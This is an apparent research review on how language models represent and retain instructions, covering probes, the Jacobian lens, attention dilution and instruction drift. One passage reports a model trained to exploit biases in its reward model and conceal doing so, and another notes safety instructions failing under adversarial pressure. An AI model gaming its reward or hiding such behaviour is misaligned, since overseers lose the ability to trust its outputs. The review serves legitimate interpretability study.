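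In this design, a given response is right for one prompt and wrong for another, so neither the prompt nor the response alone should reveal the label. To reach 0.85 to 0.95 in the later result, the probes presumably used some information about whether the two matched. The activations seem to encode whether the text so far fits the request. "Monitoring" may be the wrong word for this, because the model had not generated most of the text, and encoding a match is different from checking or correcting its own work.

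This also helps reconcile the high scores with the 0.54 to 0.58 that Heo and colleagues found halfway through a response. Their labels came from the model's own failures, many of which hadn't happened yet at that point. For example, a model told to end its response with an exact phrase can't have broken that instruction by the middle.

### What activations predict about a model's own responses

Testing for planning requires responses that the model wrote itself. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used such responses from eight models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Small neural networks used activations at the end of the prompt to predict how long the response would be, which animal would appear in a story, which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, and whether its answer would be correct. All of these predictions beat guessing,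 even when the test prompts came from another dataset.

This may not be planning, although Dong and colleagues call it that. If a model always picks its most probable next token, as theirs did, the prompt determines the entire response, so everything about the response is predictable in principle from the prompt, whether or not the model planned it. For example, hard maths problems lead to long solutions, so a probe that recognises hard problems will predict the length. Planning also seems to depend on the kind of text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for information about later words in models' activations and treated it as specific to tasks such as rhyming and absent for general text.

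A probe has to predict better than the prompt's surface features do. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for maths and coding problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a linear probe on activations before the response predicted success in maths with an AUROC of 0.84. A classifier that used only the words of the question reached 0.64, and the question's length alone reached 0.61, so this model's activations held more information about success than these simple features did. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, length alone (0.73) did better than the probe (0.68).

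Predictions became worse when the model reasoned for longer. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate rose from 87% to 92%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so the linear probe may have missed some information that was still there. Still, a longer response leaves more room for later steps to change the outcome, so compliance over 5,000 tokens might also be harder to predict, although these experiments didn't test such instructions.

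Random sampling also limits how well a probe can predict compliance before the response begins. Suppose a model receives the same French prompt 100 times and stays in French 31 times. Its activations before the first token are the same in all 100 runs, so a probe could at best estimate the 31% rate. It couldn't predict which runs will stay in French, because that depends on the words the model samples later.

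### What else a probe can detect

A probe's high accuracy can come entirely from how researchers assemble their data. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether Qwen3-14B represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation) differently. They took the problems for each kind of reasoning from a separate benchmark, and a linear probe distinguished the three kinds with 100% accuracy. After they removed from the activations whatever a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and response length, accuracy fell to 33.5%, the level of guessing.

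The fall from 100% is less significant than it sounds, because each benchmark tested exactly one kind of reasoning. Removing all trace of the benchmark was bound to remove the kind of reasoning too, even if the model did represent it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have removed genuine information, but their experiment is still a useful warning that the original 100% couldn't be interpreted. Heo and colleagues' data have a milder version of the problem, because instruction type and success were correlated but not identical.

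Sadhu and colleagues found that a probe for compliance may work without the rule. Each input paired a rule with a description of a case, such as a 90-day limit on storing personal data and a company that had kept it for 400 days. The probe separated violations from compliant cases with an AUROC of 0.952. When they deleted the rule and refitted the probe, it scored 0.955, so it had apparently learned how descriptions of violations tend to be worded.

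They then combined two rules with two cases, so that each case broke one rule and satisfied the other. Their original probes fell to between 0.50 and 0.54, and the best probe they trained on the new data reached 0.67. A language model that reasoned step by step scored 0.85 on a subset, so the problem was solvable. On IFEval, the benchmark Heo and colleagues adapted, Sadhu and colleagues' probe scored 0.628, compared with 0.574 for a classifier based only on which words appeared.

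### Does compliance fail suddenly?

All these experiments used short exchanges. One exploratory study followed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct through 26 long dialogues, 14 with an instruction never to use contractions and 12 with safety instructions under adversarial pressure. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, and in 20 of those the change looked abrupt rather than gradual, most often around the tenth turn. Activations from two of the model's 80 layers predicted with 85.7% accuracy whether a dialogue would fail, and the activations associated with failure looked alike for both kinds of instruction. That similarity, unlike the other results, would be evidence for one shared direction.

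The evidence is weak. All 12 safety dialogues failed, so only the 14 dialogues on contractions could test whether activations distinguish success from failure. The 85.7% accuracy means 12 of those 14 were predicted correctly, using two layers chosen from 80. At turn 5, accuracy was 71.4%, or 10 of 14, while predicting failure every time would have got 9 right. The study recorded activations only every five turns, so it could have missed gradual changes. Failures also tend to come later in a dialogue than compliant turns, so the shared pattern may partly reflect the length of the conversation. The study tested only one model and included no interventions.

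### Why a predictor is not yet a goal

A direction that predicts compliance is only correlated with it, and even a very accurate one may not represent the model's goal. Suppose a model told to answer in French slips into English more often when the user writes in English. A probe that detects the user's language would then predict the slips, even though the user's language isn't part of the model's goal.

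A general compliance direction also doesn't specify what the model should do. Its value could be equally high for a model about to obey "answer only in French" and one about to obey "answer only in German", so something else has to make the next word French. A direction specific to French or an instruction vector would be a better candidate, because both at least distinguish one instruction from another.

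A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes to read the first digit of the correct sum from a model's activations. The probes were over 90% accurate, even though the model sometimes gave a wrong answer. The activations may have held partial information that the model failed to turn into the right output, or the probes may have learned to do some of the addition themselves. Either way, the information the probes found did not determine the model's answer.

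A direction acts as a maintained goal only if changing it changes what the model writes in the way this particular instruction requires. It must also stay active, or return when needed, while the model writes thousands of tokens about other things.

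## Does the model keep representing an instruction while writing about something else?

When a model has been told to answer in French, activations that represent French late in the answer may reflect only the French text already written. A better test uses an instruction that leaves the text unchanged. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The sentence is the same whatever the model is told to think about, so any trace of aquariums in the activations on its tokens must come from the prompt.

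### Thinking about aquariums while copying a sentence

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested nine Claude models, the newest being Opus 4.1. For each concept, Lindsey recorded a vector from the model's activations when it was about to talk about that concept. Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the residual stream at each token of the copied sentence, using the vectors of unrelated words as a baseline. A second version of each prompt told the model *not* to think about the word.

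In every model, "think about aquariums" raised the similarity above both the baseline and the level for "don't think about aquariums". In most models, the similarity stayed above the baseline even with "don't think". Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. At least in Opus 4.1, the prompt had to address the model. When it said only that the user often thinks, or doesn't often think, about the word, the gap between the positive and negative versions shrank or disappeared.

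The gap was usually larger in older, less capable models, so this skill doesn't seem to grow with capability. In the Claude 3 models, the concept was still represented above the baseline in the final layer, where it could push the model towards saying the word. In Opus 4.1, it had dropped to the baseline by that layer. Lindsey suggests that newer models may be more certain of the next word, which drowns out everything else in the last layers.

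Lindsey offers a mundane explanation for the basic effect, which is that some attention heads probably attend to earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately. They would then carry traces of "aquariums" to every later token whatever the prompt asked for. To explain the gap between "think" and "don't think", Lindsey proposes that the model also computes how much attention a word or sentence should get and stores the result in its keys, where it attracts or repels certain heads. The experiment tested neither mechanism. Under both, the model would retrieve the concept from the cache for each token, so nothing would have to stay active in between. The similarity also varied sharply from one token to the next, with no obvious pattern.

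### The Jacobian lens

A concept vector detects only the concept that a researcher thought to look for. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method that turns any activation into a ranked list of words. Lindsey also worked on this study, so it isn't independent of the first. The method, called the Jacobian lens, works like this:

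1. Pick a layer $l$ and a token position $t$ in some text, and calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream there would change the final layer $L$, at that position and at every later position $t'$. The result is a Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives.
2. Average these matrices over all positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{\,L}}{\partial h_t^{\,l}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

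3. To read an activation $h$ from layer $l$, multiply it by $J_l$ and apply the model's usual last step, which normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h)\big)$$

4. Sort the vocabulary by score and read off the top few words.

The averaging removes whatever is specific to one text, leaving a measure of how strongly an activation disposes the model to say a word, now or later. The lens also gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. They use the term "J-space" for the activations that such small combinations can form. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

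Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of its layers, the words from the lens are mostly noise. Between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network, a range Gurnee and colleagues call the workspace, the words describe what the text is about or steps in a calculation. After that, they are mostly predictions of the next token.

The lens has two limitations for studying instructions. It has one direction per token, so a rule such as "never use contractions" has no direction of its own, although Gurnee and colleagues also built extensions for longer words and phrases. The texts were also only 128 tokens long, so the average covers effects at most 127 tokens ahead, and the lens could miss information that first affects the output thousands of tokens later.

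### How much control does the instruction give?

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" over a range of layers and "fruit", "thinking" and "imagery" at others. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, the lens gave "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

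Over many such trials, the target almost never reached the top of the list without an instruction. It did so in a substantial fraction of trials when the prompt said to think about it, and in a smaller fraction when the prompt called it irrelevant. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as control on request. The results in the paper's appendix suggest weaker control. Merely mentioning the target put it at the top in most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it added only a little. "Do not think about X" gave almost the same result as a bare mention. In another test with 40 concepts, the concept reached the top five at some copied token in nearly every trial, whether the prompt said to think about it or not to think about it.

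These results fit Lindsey's deflationary explanation, in which attention heads carry any prominent word forward. Copying can't explain the arithmetic, since neither "nine" nor "seven" was in the prompt. But the model could have calculated both numbers once, while reading the instruction, and retrieved them later.

The instruction also seems to add a representation without changing how the model encodes the text. When the prompt included an instruction to imagine that some JavaScript was Python, the lens score for "python" rose. A separate probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, responded strongly to real Python but barely to the instruction.

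### Does the model use what the lens finds?

The model copies the same sentence with or without the citrus fruits, so the copying task doesn't show whether it uses such content. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with tasks where the answer depends on the content. One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions at every position, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

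Most of this effect appears to come from the J-space. In a version with 90 prompts, the researchers built a vector for each unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they also held the relevant J-space content at its original values. Success varied by subject, with one set of swaps working in 42 of 48 trials on countries and none of 48 on numbers.

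One example comes close to showing a goal that guides the writing. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the second line began. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it. But the swap covered every position, so it doesn't show whether the model kept the plan active through the line or worked it out again at each word.

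The result most relevant to the French example comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in Spanish. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all these tasks, but continuing the text didn't depend on it. This fits Xiang's explanation that text in a language tends to continue in that language. However, the test had no instruction to use Spanish, and the swap covered only the question's tokens, so the model could still read the original passage.

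A model can also keep following a format rule when the lens shows nothing about it. In eleven passages with a fixed line width, Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right places, but the lens showed almost no character counts. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model had to say how long a line was, the counts appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed an answer of 46 to 65.

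### How long do the contents last?

In the workspace layers, the lens's top word stays the same across nearby tokens more often than it would if the positions were shuffled. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that abstract content persists. But neighbouring tokens have nearly the same context, so the model could instead be computing the same word separately at each one.

They tested persistence more directly with lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read were in the lens's top 25 at any comma across all workspace layers, and only one or two in any single layer. Earlier words dropped out as new ones arrived. When all the words were animals, nearly all of them appeared in the lens within the first few items, including animals the model hadn't read yet, so the lens was evidently showing the category rather than a memory of each item. When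 the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a new category, not the passage of tokens alone, clears the old content. But in a list of animals, every new word activates the category again. Testing whether the category lasts without this repetition would require following the list with text that neither mentions the animals nor introduces a competing subject.

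Some content disappears and comes back within a sentence. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and work out a sum while copying, the two tended to occupy different tokens. In one example, the lens showed the fruit at "ook" in "crookedly" and the answer to the sum at "on". At tokens where the lens showed one, it also showed the other only 9% of the time, compared with 29% when the researchers paired unrelated prompts. Each still appeared in most responses, though the share containing the sum's answer fell from 95% to 72%. If the fruit can be absent at one token and present at a later one, the model doesn't need an unbroken representation to keep thinking about it.

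### Sustained or rebuilt?

A representation could last in two ways. Its presence at one token could cause its presence at the next, or the model could rebuild it at every token by reading the instruction from the cache. Either could produce the same measurements, because a probe or lens would find the concept at token after token in both cases.

A transformer can't sustain a representation indefinitely just by copying it from one token to the next. Each layer's attention reads what the layer below produced at earlier positions, so information moves up at least one layer each time it passes to a later token. In a model with 80 layers, it can take at most 80 such steps, and after that it can continue only through the words the model writes. If "orange" first appears at the same layer on ten tokens in a row, none of those appearances can be a copy of the one before. Each must come from information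 at a lower layer, such as the instruction's own tokens or information in a form that the lens can't read.

The closest thing to a sustained representation is therefore the relay of information about the instruction through later tokens. A single step can span thousands of tokens, so a few steps could cover a long conversation.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the paper, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache regard the model's lack of autonomous recurrent activity as a key difference from the brain, where loops between regions sustain a representation. They acknowledge that successive layers can imitate some of this recurrence, and that the model's output feeds back into its later processing. They also describe all past tokens as equally available to attention. The tokens are all equally available in storage, but the model may give some more attention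 weight than others. Gurnee and colleagues likewise argue that the workspace does not have to maintain information because of attention, so its contents may change more abruptly from token to token than a person's thoughts do.

One of their experiments shows that content can stay unused until it is relevant. They added the "lightning" direction to the activations while the model read a question about whether it could detect an injected thought. The model didn't use the word until the point in its answer where it had to name the thought. It presumably retrieved the word by attending back to the question.

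They also looked for the attention heads that move such content between tokens. Using only the weights, they selected the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that pass on J-space directions most strongly and faithfully. Switching off those heads cut the model's rate of reporting an injected thought from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not lower it. In the worst-affected layers, only 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained, compared with 86% when random heads were switched off. Much of the lens's output at a token therefore depends on information from elsewhere in the text. But the heads could be reading the instruction directly or relaying it from later tokens, and this experiment can't distinguish the two because switching the heads off would disrupt both.

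Dehaene and Naccache describe another test, which Lindsey devised after they suggested adapting a conditioning experiment. In each sequence, the first word determines the last, so that "violin" always leads to "river", with a varying number of distractors in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the model when there were distractors but not when the two words were adjacent, so the J-space seems to help the model connect words that are separated. But the removal could have interfered with registering "violin", carrying the information forward or retrieving it at the end, so the result doesn't show whether the model relays the information or rebuilds it.

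The clearest case of a model rebuilding a representation involves a goal learned in training rather than one given in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. At the start of its responses, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", while a comparison model showed neither. Activations don't carry over between conversations, so the model must have produced this representation from its weights each time. An instruction exists only in the prompt, so the model would have to rebuild it from there.

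### An experiment that would tell them apart

An experimenter could separate rebuilding from relay by blocking each in turn. After the model has written some text, one intervention would block all further attention to the instruction, as the causal mask does for later tokens. The other would leave the instruction readable but remove its representation from the tokens written since.

| Intervention | If each token reads the instruction itself | If later tokens relay it |
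|---|---|---|
| Block attention to the instruction | The representation disappears | The representation remains |
| Remove the representation from the tokens in between | It returns at the next token | It stays away |

If it survived each intervention alone but not both together, either route would be enough by itself. Each intervention needs a control, such as blocking an irrelevant sentence of the same length, because any disturbance this large might damage the output.

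A suitable format rule would be "write every number in words", because a passage without numbers doesn't show whether the rule is in force. The experimenter could give the model the same passage under this rule and under "write every number in digits", then check whether the activations still distinguish the two rules and whether the model writes the next number correctly. The activations might show no difference during the passage, yet the model might still write the next number in words under the first rule. In that case, the model would be retrieving the rule only when a number was due, without representing it during the passage.

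Neither Lindsey nor Gurnee and colleagues ran this experiment, with either a held thought or a format rule. Their closest test of a standing instruction used a system prompt that told Sonnet 4.5 to play a character. The lens often showed "fictional" and "disclaimer" at the start of the model's turns. The same words also appeared in conversations of up to about 8,000 tokens in which the assistant had gradually drifted out of its usual character, so they may reflect how the assistant had been speaking rather than the instruction.

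Researchers outside Anthropic could run the experiment, because the lens code is public and works on open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect and alter. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on one such model, so those findings are not unique to Claude.

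## Why does attention to an instruction shrink as the text grows?

If a model has to rebuild its representation of an instruction from the cache at each token, that representation depends on what attention retrieves. Attention dilution tends to reduce how much is retrieved from the instruction as the text grows, because more tokens share a fixed total of attention weight.

### The arithmetic of dilution

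Suppose an instruction has $P$ tokens and the text contains $t$ others. Suppose also that a head gives each of the other tokens the score $s$ and each instruction token the higher score $s+d$. After the softmax, the instruction's share of attention is

$$\frac{P e^{s+d}}{P e^{s+d} + t e^{s}} = \frac{P e^{d}}{P e^{d} + t}$$

The score advantage $d$ measures how much better the instruction matches the current query than the rest of the text does. For a system prompt of 200 tokens, the formula gives these shares:

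| Total length in tokens | Share if $d = 0$ | Share if $d = 3$ | $d$ needed for a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 83% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 29% | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 4% | 4.8 |

With no advantage, the share is simply the instruction's fraction of the text. An advantage of 3 makes each instruction token count about 20 times as much as any other token, which delays the decline without stopping it. Solving the formula for $d$ gives the advantage needed to hold the share at a fixed level $\pi$:

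$$d = \ln t - \ln P + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Only the first term changes as the text grows, so $d$ has to rise with the logarithm of $t$. Each tenfold increase in $t$ requires $d$ to rise by about 2.3, whatever the share.

Real scores vary from token to token, but the formula still holds exactly if $e^d$ is the average exponentiated score of the instruction's tokens divided by that of the others. Attention to the instruction must then fall unless $d$ keeps rising. Xiang proves that $d$ can't rise forever, because each layer normalises its input before attention, which limits how large the scores can get. If $\Delta$ is the gap between a query's highest and lowest scores, the instruction's share of attention is at most $Pe^{\Delta}/(P+t)$.

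In practice, most texts are too short for this limit to matter. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, Xiang found a median gap of about 2 before training and, after training, 17 to 18 in three of the early layers. With a gap of 17, the limit would not force the share of a 200-token prompt below 100% until the text reached billions of tokens. So if a trained model's attention to its system prompt declines after 5,000 tokens, or even 100,000, the cause is the scores the model has learned to compute, not a limit set by the softmax.

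*Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats dilution as more automatic than this. It attributes failures in long conversations partly to dilution and says that standard attention gives all tokens equal weight, which would be true only if all the scores were equal. In one of its examples, a user tells a chatbot to begin every response with the letter "o", and the chatbot does so in its first answer but not in its second. Dilution is unlikely to be the cause, because the conversation is only about 60 words long by then and the user's instructions make up about a third of it.

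### What Li and colleagues measured

Li and colleagues seem to have been the first to systematically measure instruction drift alongside attention. They wrote 100 system prompts for their paired chatbots, covering multiple-choice answers, characters to play, answer formats, facts to remember and languages to speak. To test whether a chatbot was still following its prompt in a given round, they replaced the simulated user's message with a probe question and scored the answer. For example, they asked a chatbot that had to reply in French, "What do you do in London as a tourist?"

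Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted from its own system prompt and gradually began to follow its partner's. It had never seen the partner's prompt, so it was presumably imitating the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 followed its own prompt better but still lost about 10%.

Li and colleagues tracked one attention head in layer 24 of LLaMA2-7B through 12 conversations. The share of its attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote an answer, then dropped sharply between answers.

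Equal scores would produce a different pattern, a smooth decline that didn't depend on who wrote the text. A 200-token prompt followed by 400 tokens of conversation would start with a 33% share, which would fall to 22% while the model wrote a 300-token answer and to 17% over a 300-token message from the user. For the share to stay flat during an answer, $d$ has to rise as the answer grows, which happens if the head gives very little weight to the new tokens.

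Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. For a simplified transformer without feed-forward parts or normalisation, they prove that the tokens a model generates stay within nearly the same narrow cone of directions as the system prompt, while tokens from a user can widen the cone. But the proof limits only the directions of vectors, not the attention weights. If the model's own tokens resemble the prompt's, they should get nearly as much attention, and the prompt's share should fall during the answer. A simpler possibility, which the experiment didn't test, is that this head attends to the prompt and the user's messages but mostly not to the model's own recent tokens, so that only the user's messages would dilute the prompt's share.

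The evidence that attention causes drift is also weak. The attention results come from one head of a 7B model without chat training, while the drift was measured in a chat model ten times its size. The summed attention weights include the first token, which is often an attention sink, so some of the measured share may have little to do with the instruction. Attention and compliance fell together, but a longer conversation could have lowered both without either affecting the other. Boosting attention to the prompt with a method called split-softmax did improve compliance, but it might also help a model that had drifted for some other reason.

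### Do attention and compliance go together?

In *Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations*, Madani, Saha and Srihari (2024) had Llama chat models continue a conversation using a particular strategy, such as offering a different perspective. In the standard layout, with the strategy in the system prompt and the conversation after it, the models' replies became more generic as conversations went on, whatever the strategy.

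Madani and colleagues then tried six other layouts, which kept only the last one, three or five messages as ordinary turns and moved the rest of the conversation into the system prompt. For each layout, they averaged the attention weight from the reply to the strategy's tokens over all heads and layers. A classifier judged whether the reply used the strategy. The best layout raised the success rate of Llama-2-7B from 14% to 77%. Across the layouts and a fine-tuned version of the model, attention and success correlated at 0.94. For Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.8. All the layouts contained the same conversation, so the length hardly varied, and the differences in attention must have come mainly from $d$.

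These correlations seem to rest on only eight configurations per model, and some of those configurations don't fit the pattern. The fine-tuned Llama-2 gave the strategy about as much attention as it got under the best layout, but succeeded 93% of the time. For Llama-3, the six layouts form three pairs, and the two layouts in each pair differ only in whether the older messages come at the beginning or the end of the system prompt. In all three pairs, the layout where the strategy got less attention had the higher success rate.

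Attention was an even worse warning sign in Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*. They use "cognitive fatigue" to mean a decline in quality during a single output, and they track it with an index that combines three signals: attention to the prompt in the last layer, how far the hidden state has moved from its value at the end of the prompt, and the model's uncertainty about the next token. When they lengthened the context from 192 to 1,446 tokens with neutral filler, attention to the prompt fell to almost nothing. Some of this drop is dilution, since a fixed passage's share of attention would fall by a factor of about 7.5 if every token scored equally.

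Marwah and colleagues then tested how well each signal could identify highly repetitive outputs. Low attention to the prompt had an AUROC of 0.31, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so attention to the prompt tended to be higher in the repetitive outputs. The researchers still gave attention the largest weight in their index, arguing that it governs instruction following, but they didn't test whether it predicts failures to follow instructions. Their outputs were also at most 120 tokens long, too short to show much about drift.

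### Reasoning draws attention away from constraints

A model that reasons before it answers adds its own text between the instruction and the answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, compared models with and without step-by-step reasoning on the IFEval benchmark and on ComplexBench, whose instructions combine several dependent constraints. Reasoning lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models on IFEval and of every model on ComplexBench. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B fell from 75% to 59%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. In some failures, a model added English text to an answer that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

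To look for a cause, they measured the average attention weight on each constraint's words while the model wrote its final answer. The weight was usually lower after reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average drop was larger when reasoning had made compliance worse than when it had improved it, especially in the early and middle layers. When reasoning helped, attention to the constraints often rose again during the answer.

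Dilution predicts some of the drop. If 600 tokens of reasoning follow a 300-token prompt and all tokens score equally, a constraint's share of attention at the start of the answer would be a third of what it would be without the reasoning. But Li, Yu and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the length of the reasoning and compliance. If dilution caused the failures, longer reasoning should lead to more of them. The content of the reasoning may matter more. In many of the failures the researchers read, the model had planned what to say but neglected simple requirements such as a word limit.

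### What counteracts dilution

Training can raise the instruction's score advantage. Li and colleagues found that the chat version of LLaMA2-7B, trained with human feedback, gave the system prompt a larger share of attention than the base model did. Madani and colleagues' fine-tuned models kept attention and success high throughout the conversation, even with the standard layout.

Attention also depends on where a passage sits in the prompt. Marwah and colleagues placed the same passage at the front, middle or end of a prompt, and it received five to ten times as much attention at the front as in the other two positions. The gap lasted for all 60 tokens they measured. This should favour system prompts, which usually come first, although an attention sink at the first token could account for some of the difference.

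A few specialised heads could also keep attending strongly to an instruction while most heads attend to it less. Suppose a layer has 32 heads and the text is 100,000 tokens long. Before the softmax, one head scores each token of a 200-token instruction 8 higher than the other tokens, and the remaining heads score all tokens equally. The specialised head still gives the instruction 86% of its attention, but the average over all the heads is only about 3%. Averages like those of Madani and colleagues and of Li, Yu and colleagues could therefore hide the specialised head, and a study of a single head, like the one in LLaMA2-7B, might examine one of the others.

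Another approach is to change the softmax itself. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, calls the flattening of attention in long texts "attention fading" and proposes a replacement that depends on the number of tokens $n$:

$$z_i \mapsto \frac{n^{s z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} n^{s z_j}} = \frac{e^{(s \ln n) z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(s \ln n) z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $s$ is now a number that the model learns separately for each head. The change multiplies every score by $s \ln n$, so a score advantage of $d$ becomes $(s \ln n)d$ and grows with the logarithm of the length, as the dilution formula requires. Nakanishi found this form by training a model with a separate learnable multiplier for each text length. The learned multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve.

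If $s$ is 0.168, the value Nakanishi used when converting a model that had already been trained, the 200-token prompt with $d = 3$ gets 89%, 68% and 40% of the attention at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, instead of 83%, 29% and 4%. The share still falls because $s \times d$ is only about 0.5. If $s \times d$ were above 1, the share would rise towards 100% as the text grew.

Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, then tested whether they could retrieve a seven-digit number placed somewhere in a much longer text. The model trained with Scalable-Softmax often retrieved it at about ten times the training length, while the ordinary model failed beyond short contexts. In texts of 8,000 tokens, even the ordinary model's most attentive head gave the number almost no attention. Switching to Scalable-Softmax during or after training helped less than using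 it from the start.

The comparison may exaggerate the benefit. Nakanishi adjusted the models' position encoding for long texts without retraining them, which made the ordinary model worse even at lengths it was trained on. Finding a number to answer a question is also easier to define than following a standing instruction, which may have no obvious match with the current query.

Xiang tested a related idea on instructions by adding a bonus to the prompt's attention scores that grew with the logarithm of the text's length. Compliance in multi-turn conversations tended to improve, but a constant bonus with the same average did just as well. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the extra attention, not from its growth with length. One drawback was that the models began to echo the instruction in their answers.

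### Does drift level off?

Many models seem to comply less with instructions as conversations get longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Robinette and colleagues (2026) that found a systematic decline across several architectures, though the decline may not continue at the same rate.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level. In one test, three open models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone, while each new turn brought a conflicting request, such as one for a personal anecdote. In another, the models played customers with a fixed goal. At each turn, the researchers measured how far the model's next-token probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, the reference for staying on task. This difference, $D_t$, fluctuated but didn't keep growing.

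To explain this, they fitted the change from one turn to the next as

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t + \text{noise}$$

and took a negative $b$ as evidence of a restoring force that pulls the model back when it strays. The inference is weak. If $D_t$ simply varied at random around a constant average, with no force at all, $b$ would still come out near −1. Two of their three estimates without reminders were −0.96 and −1.05. The rewriting test also lasted only eight turns, and a difference from GPT-4.1 may reflect style as much as drift.

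Reminders of the goal helped somewhat. Among the simulated customers, they reduced the average difference by 6% to 12%, and a judge model rated the replies 16% to 27% higher. But the estimated stable level for the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, so the effect was less consistent than Dongre and colleagues suggest.

Dilution also predicts a decline that slows down. With a 200-token prompt, equal scores and 300 tokens per round, the prompt's share falls from 40% after the first round to 25% after the second, but only from 7.7% after the eighth to 6.9% after the ninth. Over a few turns, such a slow decline could easily look like a stable level. Telling the two apart would require much longer conversations, in which a diluted share would keep falling towards zero.

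Most of the attention measurements come from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, many of them several years old. *Attention Drift* (2026) examines newer systems, including Qwen3.5 9B and GPT-oss 120B, but only the small modules that draft several tokens ahead for the main model to check. As these modules draft more tokens, their attention shifts from the attention sink to their own recent tokens. The study didn't measure attention to instructions, so it leaves open whether the main models' attention to a system prompt shrinks in the same way.

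## Do attention weights show how much an instruction shapes the output?

Attention dilution can explain instruction drift only if an instruction's share of attention reflects its effect on the output. Researchers were already debating in 2019 whether attention weights show how much an input affects the output, mostly in work on recurrent networks.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the common practice of highlighting the words with the largest attention weights as the reason for a model's prediction. Most of the models sorted texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. A recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of those states, which the model used to make its prediction.

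"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words in each text by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others. One was based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with a small change to a word's input. The other was based on how much the output changed when the word was deleted. On Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, the attention ranking's average agreement ranged across datasets from 0.08 to 0.47 with the gradient ranking and from 0.05 to 0.44 with the deletion ranking. Replacing the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately raised agreement with gradients to between 0.48 and 0.84.

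"Attention is not Explanation" also reports tests that changed the attention weights but left the hidden states alone. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". A very different set highlighted "was" and gave the same score, and shuffling the weights at random moved the score by a median of only 0.006.

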